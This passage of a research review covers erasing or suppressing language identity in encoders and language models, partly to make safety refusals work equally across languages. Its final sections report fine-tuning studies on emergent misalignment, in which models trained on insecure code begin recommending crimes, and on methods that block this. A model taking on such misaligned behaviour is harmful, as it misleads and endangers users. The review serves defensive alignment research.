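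The decision to refuse can therefore be based on a language-invariant representation, but the model needs information about the language from another source to write its answer. Yamamoto and colleagues keep that information by storing the component that LEACE removes, *x* − *x′*, aligning what remains with English, and then adding the stored component back.

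## Erasing language from encoders and embedding models

Researchers first tried to remove language identity from encoders, models that turn a text into a vector, called an embedding, for use by a classifier or search engine. Erasure is easiest in encoders because they don't write answers, so losing language identity does no harm. These experiments tested whether a skill learned in one language carries over better to others once language identity is gone, but none measured refusals.

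### Carrying a classifier into another language

In 2016, Chen and colleagues trained an adversarial network to rate reviews, using 650,000 English Yelp reviews with ratings and 150,000 Chinese hotel reviews without them. The adversary (the language classifier) raised accuracy by 13.4 points in Chinese, where there were five possible ratings, and from 48.0% to 54.5% in Arabic, where there were three. The network scored 58.7% and 75.6% on the corresponding English tasks, so the adversary closed a little under half of the gap between Chinese and English and about a quarter of the gap between Arabic and English.

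The simpler method of translating the reviews into English and classifying the translations achieved most of the improvement without erasure, scoring 39.7% in Chinese and 52.5% in Arabic. The English and Chinese reviews also covered different kinds of business, so the adversary may have removed differences in subject matter along with language.

The word vectors of 2016 matched languages only loosely. The multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-R, which appeared a few years later, learned from text in about 100 languages, and their vectors needed less correction. In *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) tested explicit alignment, a method closely related to erasure that trains an encoder to give matching words in translated sentences similar vectors. They trained each aligned encoder on English examples of four tasks: judging whether one sentence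 follows from another, finding names, tagging parts of speech and parsing grammar. They then tested it in nine languages, using five random seeds for every run.

Most of the gains reported in earlier papers disappeared. With mBERT, the best alignment methods helped slightly on tagging and parsing. With XLM-R, none helped. XLM-R's accuracy on the sentence-inference task was 76.4% without alignment and 76.0% or 76.1% with Wu and Dredze's own two methods, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. A larger XLM-R without alignment reached 80.4%. Using a better model helped the weaker languages more than aligning a worse one did. This fits the near-absence of a refusal gap in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

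Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues (2025) later used adversarial training at a larger scale. In *UniBERT*, they trained small encoders on 107 languages with a language classifier as the adversary. They report that fine-tuning these encoders on all languages together, rather than on each one separately, gave an average relative improvement of 7.72% over four tasks. Larger encoders without the adversary gained 1.17% from the same change. This comparison does not isolate the adversary's effect, because small models may gain more from pooled data anyway and UniBERT also learned by imitating mBERT.

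In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024, first presented in 2022) left the encoder unchanged and projected the span of the language means out of its embeddings. They estimated the means from 10,000 web sentences per language, with no translations. In one test, they trained a classifier on English Amazon reviews and applied it to reviews in English, French, German and Japanese. With XLM-R embeddings, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3% at the default setting and to 82.4% when they removed only two directions. With XLM, an older encoder, accuracy did not change. The team had already normalised these embeddings in a way that made mean-centring redundant, so the gains reflect what projection adds to mean-centring and may understate what erasure adds to untouched embeddings.

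### Searching a collection in several languages

The same projection had a much larger effect on search. Xie and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of questions and candidate answers in 11 languages, with one correct answer to each question in each language. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A version of mBERT fine-tuned on question–answer pairs within single languages scored 23.4 before projection and 45.9 after. Mean-centring alone raised the score to 44.7.

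A simplified calculation explains why. The search engine ranks candidates by the dot product of their embeddings with the embedding of the query. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a language part and a meaning part, and that the two are perpendicular. Then

score = language match + meaning match

Suppose a retrieval score adds a meaning match to a language match, and the language match is 0.3 for two texts in the same language and 0 otherwise. A German query might have a meaning match of 0.6 with the correct Italian document and 0.4 with an irrelevant German one. The irrelevant document ranks higher because its total score is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the correct one. Erasing the language part reduces the irrelevant document's score to 0.4, so the correct document ranks higher.

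In *LangSAE Editing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this crowding in a collection of passages in ten languages. For Chinese queries, an average of 17 of the top 20 results were irrelevant passages in Chinese. The team then edited the embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector with a few features from a large set and rebuilds the vector from them. Before rebuilding, they switched off the features that were active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts. The average number of irrelevant Chinese passages fell to 5.3.

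The average ranking score over the ten query languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.536 to 0.653. Rebuilding the vectors without switching any features off gave 0.541, so the gain came from switching features off. Some of those features were common to several languages, though, so part of the gain may come from removing something that all texts share.

The largest improvement comes from the study of document embeddings by Fan and colleagues, who applied LEACE to summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they mixed 1,024 matching pairs with 1,760 unmatched summaries and searched for each summary's counterpart. With the multilingual encoder E5-large, the correct German or Italian counterpart ranked first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after it. For French and Italian, which are closer to each other, accuracy rose from 83.1%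 to 98.3%. When they erased the source of a text instead of its language, congressional bills and newspaper articles, which had tended to form separate clusters, grouped better by topic.

Erasure helped more when the erased attribute dominated the embeddings. In the German and French summaries, the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the datasets of paired documents, the share of variance along this direction correlated at 0.79 with the relative improvement in search. Fan and colleagues also tested 28 tasks that involve finding a sentence's translation in another language, and 15 of the scores changed by less than 0.01. The candidates in such a task are all in the target language, so the language match adds the same amount to each.

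This account is incomplete because the language and meaning parts are not exactly perpendicular in practice. The language part of a query can resemble the meaning part of some candidates more than others, which distorts the ranking even when all the candidates are in one language. When Xie and colleagues matched sentences in 36 languages with their English translations, projection raised XLM-R's accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1%. With LaBSE, an encoder that had already learned from millions of translation pairs, accuracy stayed at 95.5%.

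Erasure can also reduce performance when a language match is useful. Xie and colleagues repeated the 11-language test with only one correct answer in the collection. Erasure raised the score from 5.9 to 23.8 when that answer was in a different language from the question, but lowered it from 84.6 to 81.6 when both were in the same language.

### Vision-language encoders: language erased, retrieval unchanged

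Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, found that nearly perfect linear erasure of language identity brought no improvement in the encoders they studied. Vision-language encoders turn images and captions into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph lies near its caption. The team tested two, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on 1,000 photographs with captions in six high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu), counting how often the correct caption ranked first. Both did far worse in the low-resource languages, and a linear classifier could identify a caption's language from its vector with more than 99% accuracy.

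Language identity may have been interfering with the encoding of meaning. LEACE reduced the language classifier's accuracy to between 3% and 5%. This was below the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 languages because the team had fitted the eraser on a different set of captions. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the correct caption ranked first.

| Encoder | Languages | Original | After LEACE | After removing 12 random directions |
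|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2 | High-resource | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | Low-resource | 44.1 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| SigLIP-2 | High-resource | 63.3 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP-2 | Low-resource | 21.7 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

This result is less surprising given how search scores are calculated. When a search compares a photograph only with Swahili captions, the language part adds nearly the same amount to every caption's score, so it can hardly change which caption ranks first. If a wrong caption has a meaning match of 0.3 and the correct one has 0.2, the wrong caption still ranks above the correct one after language is erased.

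Han and colleagues tested where in the encoder meaning is lost. The vector for a caption comes from its final token, so they replaced that token's internal state in each Swahili caption with the state from the English translation, three layers before the end, and let the remaining layers run. MetaCLIP-2's accuracy in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost exactly its accuracy in English. Using states from unrelated English captions instead reduced average accuracy across the five low-resource languages from 44.1% to 7.7%, so the gain depended on the content of the translation. The substitution is close to giving the encoder an English caption, so the recovery is unremarkable as a fix, but it locates the deficit in the state that the earlier layers produce.

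Averaging the vectors of the five low-resource versions of a caption raised accuracy to 77.8%, so each version must hold part of the meaning, with errors that partly cancel out. An eraser that works on one version at a time cannot supply the information in the other four.

A similar limit appears in the Swiss court data. MiniLM, a small encoder designed for English, found a summary's German or Italian counterpart 0.3% of the time before erasure and 2.3% after it. E5-large already represented the content of the summaries well before erasure, but language information obscured it. MiniLM represented little of that content, so erasure could uncover little.

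For refusals, the closest match to the vision-language case is Yoruba and Zulu, where the late layers hold little signal of harm. Better-supported languages have that signal, but the large gains in mixed-language search, such as the Swiss court search, are still weak evidence about refusals, because a model deciding whether to refuse reads one prompt and doesn't rank it against documents in other languages. Language could still interfere by shifting all the prompts in a language towards one side of a threshold learned in English. The sentiment experiments come closer to testing this, and their gains were large with 2016 word vectors but small with later encoders.

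### Comparing erasure with random directions

A change in performance after erasing language may have nothing to do with language. Removing any set of directions from a vector can lower performance by discarding useful content, or raise it by discarding what was mostly noise. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the benefit of removing the language signal could cancel the harm of losing content. Removing the same number of random directions gives an estimate of the effect of removal itself.

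Removing the 12 random directions in the table had about the same effect as LEACE. The control mattered more when Han and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to remove 128 directions. This lowered MetaCLIP-2's accuracy in the low-resource languages only from 44.1% to 43.8%, while removing 128 random directions lowered it to 40.9%. Either the language directions held less of the content that the task needs, or a small benefit from erasing language offset part of the loss. In SigLIP-2, the corresponding difference was only 0.8 points.

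Erasing random directions is an imperfect control for erasing language directions, because the same number of language directions can account for far more of the variance. In a vector with *d* entries, *k* random directions account on average for a fraction *k*/*d* of the total variance, so 12 out of 1,000 account for 1.2%. If erasing language does more damage than erasing random directions, the reason may simply be that it removed more of the vector. A stricter control would match the variance removed as well as the number of directions.

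Fan and colleagues compared LEACE with removing the first principal component, in tests that erased the source of a text rather than its language. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases, removing the component gave erratic results, sometimes better than LEACE and sometimes worse than no erasure. On unrelated legal search tasks, it sharply reduced performance, whereas LEACE left performance almost unchanged.

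The rise from 17.5% to 82.6% in the Swiss data hardly needs a random control, though changes of a few points do. LEACE removes only one direction for two languages, and a random direction would carry about a thousandth of the variance. The vision-language result also covers only what a linear eraser can remove. Han and colleagues tried to erase nonlinear traces with an adversarial network, but the network did not remove them well enough to show whether they matter.

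### Retraining the encoder

Huang, Yu and colleagues made erasure part of training in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*. Their loss adds two terms. The first rewards ranking relevant English documents above irrelevant ones. The second is the average absolute correlation between the entries of the embedding and the language labels, which is zero when the embedding linearly guards language. The second term needs only text whose language is known, and they used three million passages in each of 16 languages. Among encoder methods, this is the closest to erasing language during safety training, because all the task examples are in English.

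The table gives three encoders' mean average precision on a search benchmark in 11 languages. The first two had learned less from translations than the third, LaBSE.

| Encoder | Original | LEACE afterwards | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 |
| mContriever | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| LaBSE | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

LEACE slightly harmed LaBSE, the encoder with the least language bias to remove, while the penalty helped all three encoders. The penalty also improved searches where the query and all documents shared a language, raising the ranking score by 13.6% for mDPR and 32.5% for mContriever. Crowding by language cannot explain this improvement, which suggests that the penalty made the English search examples used in training more useful in other languages, as expected under the proposal for refusals. Some of the gain may come from the millions of extra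 passages. Training on the same passages with shuffled language labels would separate the two explanations, much as erasing random directions serves as a control for erasing language.

Han and colleagues retrained only the first three or four layers of their encoders, using captions translated into all 11 languages, to move the translations of each caption towards a common vector. Accuracy in the low-resource languages rose from 44.1% to 53.7% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 38.8% in SigLIP-2, and it rose slightly in the high-resource languages. A classifier could still identify the language from MetaCLIP-2's last layer about two-thirds of the time, so the improvement did not require removing language identity completely.

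The effect depended on which languages were in the training data. In a smaller test with SigLIP-2, training on all 11 languages raised low-resource accuracy from 38% to 49%. Training on only the six high-resource languages lowered it to 16%, even though accuracy in those six held steady. Aligning only the languages with plentiful translations can therefore reduce accuracy in the languages where it was already lowest.

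## Suppressing language in a model while it solves problems

A chat model, unlike an encoder, has to answer in the user's language, so erasing language identity could help it work out an answer but make it worse at writing that answer in the right language. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematics problems. A problem has the same numerical answer in every language, so one program can check whether the model solved it, whatever language it used. A second program can identify the language of the answer.

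Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment in *When Less Language is More*. (A different Zhao team proved the bounds on domain adaptation.) The paper draws on neuroscience findings that the brain's language network stays largely inactive while people reason. If language models also keep reasoning and language apart, suppressing the language component should let a model use reasoning skills learned mainly in English in every language. The experiment applies the proposal for refusals to reasoning, using the version that edits a finished model while it reads a prompt.

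### How the suppression works

The team took 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. At each layer, they found the directions *U* that separate the languages' average vectors at the last prompt token, as in subspace projection. They then edited the vector *h* of every prompt token:

*h′* = *h* − λ*UU*ᵀ*h*

Setting λ = 1 removes the whole language component. The main experiments used values between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers, which weakens the component, and between −0.4 and 0 in the upper layers, which strengthens it before the model produces its output.

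Each edit is mild, but the edits accumulate because the residual stream is a running total. If neighbouring layers used the same directions and added nothing new along them, ten edits at λ = 0.3 would leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the original component. Real layers keep adding to that component, so the true reduction is probably smaller. Any λ below 1 shrinks the language signal without removing it, so this is suppression rather than erasure in the strict sense used so far.

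### Gains in accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. XWinograd tests common sense by asking which of two options fits a gap in a sentence. M-MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. With language suppressed, average accuracy rose in all ten models on all three benchmarks. The table gives percentages before and after suppression for five of the models. Language fidelity is the share of answers in the language of the prompt.

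| Model | MGSM accuracy | MGSM language fidelity | XWinograd accuracy | M-MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.4 → 58.5 | 90.3 → 91.2 | 65.1 → 70.2 | 52.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 84.4 | 68.1 → 74.0 | 61.3 → 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 → 85.4 | 27.2 → 27.3 | 85.1 → 88.0 | 73.9 → 76.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 → 48.2 | 84.4 → 84.4 | 63.9 → 65.5 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
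| QwQ-32B | 83.3 → 84.6 | 56.4 → 60.5 | 86.8 → 88.2 | 76.3 → 79.1 |

The gains on MGSM are small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 69.82% to 70.76%, or 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. Its accuracy rose in nine languages, including Swahili (16.8% to 20.0%), stayed the same in Thai, and fell in Bengali (67.6% to 64.4%). R1-Distill-Llama-8B doubled its Swahili score, but only from 8 correct answers to 16.

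Some of the improvement may come from the way Zhao and colleagues chose λ. They searched a grid of values for the best results, which tends to produce apparent gains even where none exist. If an edit did nothing useful but randomly changed a language's score by about two points, the best of ten independent settings would beat the unedited model by about three points on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of the method, reports that the code Zhao and colleagues released selects a separate pair of λ values for each language, gives accuracy twice the weight of fidelity, and never selects the unedited model. Punglia and colleagues could not tell whether this version of the code produced the published figures.

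English scores also rose, which is odd if the problem is interference from other languages. On XWinograd, Qwen2.5-7B's English score rose from 73.0% to 78.0%, although in plots of its vectors on mathematics problems, suppression hardly moved the English ones. Zhao and colleagues take such gains as a sign that even well-supported languages suffer from interference. The gains may instead come from the search for λ. The main comparison was with the unedited model, so we can't tell from it whether suppressing random directions would have worked as well.

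Varying the strength of the edit gives better evidence. In the three models the team examined most closely, MGSM accuracy rose as they suppressed more of the language component and fell when they amplified it, steeply in QwQ-32B. Picking the best setting from a grid wouldn't produce this pattern.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found a similar effect with a simpler edit. They used 50 translated questions to compute an average vector for each language, subtracted it from the English average, and added γ times the difference to the vector at the last prompt token. At γ = 1, this is mean-centring with the English mean in place of the overall mean. On held-out questions, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose, peaking between γ = 2 and γ = 3, and fell when γ was negative. Larger models gained less. The models answered by choosing a letter,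 so the experiment could not show whether the edit made them drift into writing English.

Zhao and colleagues also compared suppression with further training on the translated MATH problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.8% on MGSM without changes, 59.0% with suppression and 60.3% after reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods was much larger in Bengali, where suppression raised accuracy from 35.2% to 40.8% and reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 49.1%, but this figure may rest on far fewer problems, since all 11 of its scores are multiples of ten, which would be very unlikely with 250 problems per language.

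### The drift into English

When Zhao and colleagues suppressed more of the language component, the models increasingly answered in English. In plots of the vectors from Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers, the clusters for French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili also moved towards the English cluster. So did the Chinese cluster, although Chinese was a major part of the model's training text.

Suppression reduced language fidelity most in the models' weaker languages. QwQ-32B still answered English and Chinese prompts in the right language at almost any suppression strength. In Thai, its language fidelity fell from 90% to below 40%, while its accuracy rose by more than ten points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that weaker languages depend more on the language component for fluent output.

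Suppressing language in the lower and middle layers raised accuracy and left fidelity fairly stable, but in the upper layers it sharply reduced fidelity in both the models' written reasoning and their final answers. The main experiments therefore amplify the component near the output.

The Thai result has two possible explanations. Suppression may have freed the model's reasoning from interference, with English answers as a side effect. Or the model may have solved more problems because it was now working in English, the language it handles best. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. Unedited models can also reason correctly but answer in the wrong language. In an extreme case, *CURE-Med* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that OpenBioLLM-Llama3-8B reasoned correctly on 36.62% of questions but answered in the right language only 1.47% of the time.

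### Counting answers that are correct and in the right language

Punglia and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of answers that are both correct and in the language of the problem. Measuring it requires checking both conditions on each answer, because it can't be calculated from the separate averages for accuracy and fidelity (the share of answers in the problem's language). After suppression, Qwen2.5-7B's published averages were 70.76% for accuracy and 84.44% for fidelity. Its joint accuracy could have been as high as 70.76%, if every answer in the wrong language was also incorrect, or as low as 55.2%, if every one was correct. For the unedited model, the possible range is 49.6% to 69.8%. The published averages therefore don't show whether suppression raised or lowered joint accuracy.

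Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. They suppressed language in layers 10 to 19 and amplified it in layers 20 to 27. The versions differed in the number of directions, the method for finding them, and the strength and form of the edit. Each version applied one fixed rule to all 11 languages. The table gives percentages for the unedited model, the most accurate version and the version with the highest joint accuracy.

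| Edit | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the reference dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, reference dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

In the unedited model, 0.2% of answers were correct but in the wrong language. With the most accurate edit, this share rose to 11.9%. This increase was larger than the overall gain in accuracy because correct answers in the right language became rarer.

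Part of that gain may simply come from the 512-token limit that Punglia and colleagues set on every answer. In the unedited model, 78.8% of Telugu answers and 36.8% of Bengali ones hit this limit. Models usually need far more tokens to write Telugu than English, so an answer that switched to English was more likely to reach its conclusion before the cut-off.

Twelve of the 37 versions beat the unedited model on accuracy, but only three beat it on joint accuracy. The version with one direction improved joint accuracy by 1.6 points with almost no loss of fidelity. Punglia and colleagues selected this version on the same problems they used to score it, so they say the improvement needs to be confirmed on new ones. If it is confirmed, a narrow edit can achieve some of what Zhao and colleagues hoped for.

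These results do not refute the published gains, as Punglia and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompts included eight worked examples in the language of the problem, and the unedited model almost always answered in that language. In the original experiment, the same model did so only 79.75% of the time, so its fidelity had room to rise. The original experiment also appears to have tuned the edit for each language, with fidelity as part of the goal. The re-examination shows that one fixed edit for all languages can raise accuracy by shifting answers into English. Finding out whether careful tuning avoids this would require measuring joint accuracy on problems that were not used in the tuning.

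### Switching the language of the prompt

If an edit helps because it moves the model into English, changing the prompt might work as well. Punglia and colleagues kept each problem in its original language but replaced the worked examples and the answer cue with English versions, without editing the model's internal state. The table shows the average change in percentage points over nine languages other than English and Chinese.

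| Model | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 | −64.7 | −40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (with visible reasoning) | +1.9 | −80.4 | −65.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.1 | −22.5 | −6.7 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.5 | −76.8 | −55.7 |

English examples alone can raise accuracy by about as much as the 0.9 to 2.4 points that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same four models. Chinese examples had mixed effects, from a gain of 3.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B to a loss of 1.7 in Qwen3-8B. The control shows that a small rise in accuracy doesn't prove that suppression separated reasoning from language. The published edits may still have raised accuracy in a different way, since fidelity did not fall in those results.

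Translating the problem itself into English raised accuracy far more, by 14 to 33 points. The models apparently lose much more accuracy from reading a problem in a weaker language than from working on it in that language. A real system would gain less, because it would not have the benchmark's own English versions, which this test used.

An explicit instruction mostly corrected the output language. Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1-9B to answer and explain in the language of the problem. Its joint accuracy in two runs was 72.5% and 72.0%, compared with about 15% without the instruction. An ordinary prompt in the original language gave 70.4% and 73.8%, so the instruction restored the model's normal performance but did not consistently improve on it.

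### Why a frozen probe fails and a retrained one succeeds

Punglia and colleagues also tested how much language identity survives when λ is 1. They estimated ten directions from the MATH problems, removed them from the vectors of MGSM problems one layer at a time, and measured how well linear probes could tell the 11 languages apart. Frozen probes were trained on the original vectors and tested on edited ones, while retrained probes were both trained and tested on edited vectors. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

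The table gives the accuracy in percent at one middle layer of each model. The third column gives the accuracy after removing the ten directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions were computed without language labels.

| Model | Frozen probe, language directions removed | Frozen probe, high-variance directions removed | Frozen probe, random directions removed | Retrained probe, language directions removed |
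|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 | 100 |

Retrained probes scored at least 99.7% across all the layers, strengths and numbers of directions tried. A small example shows how a frozen probe can fail while a retrained one succeeds. Suppose vectors have two entries, and only the first differs between languages on the problems used to find the language directions. On new problems, the English vector is (5, 1) and the Swahili vector is (1, 0), so the second entry differs a little too. A probe trained on these vectors might add the entries and label a vector English if the sum is above 3.5, which is right every time. Removing the first entry leaves sums of 1 and 0. The frozen probe now labels everything Swahili, while a retrained probe uses a threshold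 of 0.5 and labels both languages correctly.

Removing the ten directions likewise makes the language averages equal only on the MATH problems used to find those directions. At the layers where they captured least, the directions accounted for only 24% to 45% of the difference between an MGSM problem and its translation.

The frozen probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the removed directions are specific to language. In three of the four models, removing high-variance directions found without labels disrupted the probe about as much.

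The later layers of a finished model resemble a frozen probe. They were trained on unedited vectors, so an edit can change the model's output even though language identity can still be recovered from the edited vectors. If a developer applies the edit and then continues training, the later layers can adapt, as a retrained probe does. Safety training after such a projection could therefore still make refusals depend on language.

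### Register, dialect and local knowledge

Correct answers to mathematics problems don't show whether suppression removes other kinds of meaning. The language of a question can indicate which country's customs or institutions the user has in mind. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of asking for the emergency number, where the answer should not always be 911. They tested a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma on academic questions and on everyday cultural questions that did not name a country.

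Adding an English direction to a middle layer of a version trained on multilingual instructions raised the academic score from 59.74% to 59.90% and lowered the cultural score from 46.90% to 46.45%. Training the base model to bring languages closer together had larger effects, with one method raising the academic score by 1.9 points and lowering the cultural score by 3.4. Adding a direction that represents local context recovered some of the loss, so the model still held part of the knowledge. This helped less in models whose languages were more strongly aligned, and the team concluded that some knowledge was permanently lost. When a model refuses a request, such a loss could lead it to direct a suicidal user to a helpline in the wrong country.

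The evidence on dialect is indirect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) took two Arabic-centred models and subtracted the average vector for Modern Standard Arabic from the average for a dialect. Adding the difference during generation moved the output towards that dialect. Dialects therefore appear as differences between averages, as languages do. An edit that suppresses differences between languages might also suppress those between dialects, depending on how far the directions overlap, but this experiment did not measure the overlap.

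Much of a model's representation of slang may also be tied to particular languages. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 features in Gemma-2-9B that responded most selectively to slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At each of the two layers they studied, about 210 features appeared in only one language's list, about 30 in two and 9 or 10 in all three. Adjusting the shared features alone made output more or less formal, even in six other languages. Suppressing language could leave these shared features intact but weaken the others, which would matter for safety if it made models worse at recognising harmful requests in casual wording.

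### English refusals to requests in other languages

A drift into English could look like an improvement on a safety test. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful Swahili requests, always in Swahili. After language suppression, it refuses 75%, but a third of those refusals are in English. The refusal rate has risen by 25 points, but the share of requests it refuses in Swahili is still 50%.

This matters less for refusals than for mathematics, because a refusal in English protects potential victims just as well as one in Swahili. But the same edit would also affect harmless requests, where an English answer may be useless to the user. And if the model still complies with some harmful requests, it may give more competent help in English than it would have in Swahili. A fair test would report the language of refusals separately and measure joint accuracy on harmless requests.

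Most safety scores don't capture these distinctions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of 200 answers that had been scored as non-harmful. The answers came from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that were told to answer in the language of a Chinese or Hindi web page. Genuine refusals made up 40.0% of the answers. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or produced nothing usable. This share falls to 34.5% if vague answers, which may be deliberate, don't count as failures.

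*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ten African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Models often failed to assist with a harmful request because their output was incoherent. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored safety and linguistic quality separately, each out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2 for safety in the African languages and 76.0 in English, and 8.4 and 74.1 for linguistic quality. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, scored 96.7 for safety in the African languages and 98.8 in English. The judge belongs to the same family as Luna and may have favoured it, but the small gap between languages is consistent with the earlier results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

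Human reviewers also need suitable categories. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety bodies in ten languages. Some answers mixed languages in every language tested except English and French. During the test, the reviewers had to add a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable", and they recommend further labels for gibberish and mixed-language output.

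To apply the prompt-language control to refusals, a researcher could leave a harmful Swahili request unchanged, surround it with English instructions and examples, and count refusals. If this raised refusals as much as suppression does, the increase under suppression would not show that language identity had been blocking refusal inside the model. The researcher could then add an instruction to reply in Swahili, to test whether the model still makes the extra refusals when it has to write them in the user's language.

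## Erasure before and during fine-tuning

Unlike edits to a finished model, edits to the residual stream during fine-tuning can change which features the model's refusals depend on. Researchers have used such edits mainly to stop models from picking up unwanted character traits. For language, they have mostly instead added a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of translations more similar.

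### Blocking a concept while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 for cases where a model learns more from its training data than the developer intended. The standard example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers with unmarked security flaws may start recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

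Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how CAFT works:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and record how its residual stream vectors differ from the original's.
2. Find the main directions of the difference, with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most, and pick the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
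4. Fine-tune the original model while projecting those directions out at selected layers, then remove the projection before use.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that CAFT reduced misaligned answers after insecure-code training about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They ran a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B, projecting out a single direction derived from the model's misaligned answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.75% of answers were misaligned. With the projection on during training and off during testing, the figure was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so nearly as often as the one trained with the random projection (8.0% against 10.4%).

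Riché and colleagues got less favourable results for CAFT in a broader test. Each of their nine setups used training data that showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming reckless. Averaged over the nine setups, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods, although the margins of error were wide.

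### Why the developer can remove the projection

CAFT applies the edit from the suppression experiments at full strength, *h′* = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *Q* now span the unwanted directions. Later layers receive nothing along these directions, so they can't learn to use them. The projection also changes the gradient. If *g* is the gradient with respect to *h′*, earlier layers receive *g* − *QQ*ᵀ*g*, so training doesn't push them to write anything along these directions.

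Suppose that a matrix *W* in a later layer reads *h′* directly. If δ is the gradient at the matrix's output, the gradient for *W* is δ*h′*ᵀ. Multiplying this by *Q* gives zero, because *h′* has no component along *Q*. Plain gradient descent therefore changes *W* by some Δ*W* for which Δ*WQ* = 0. Once the developer removes the projection, the matrix's output is

(*W* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Wh* + Δ*Wh′*

The original weights respond to the restored directions as before, but the changes added by training do not respond to them. In practice, this holds only approximately, because transformers rescale vectors before each matrix acts on them and common optimisers scale the step separately for each parameter. Many of these studies also train small adapters, whose random initial weights can respond to *Q*.

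Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found evidence that stopping later layers from reading a subspace matters more than stopping earlier layers from writing to it. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and extracted a small subspace from the differences in the model's activations. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. In a separate pair of runs, Nadaf instead removed the subspace from the weight gradients, so that training could not write along it. This barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without. The two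 experiments trained different sets of parameters, so the comparison is not exact.

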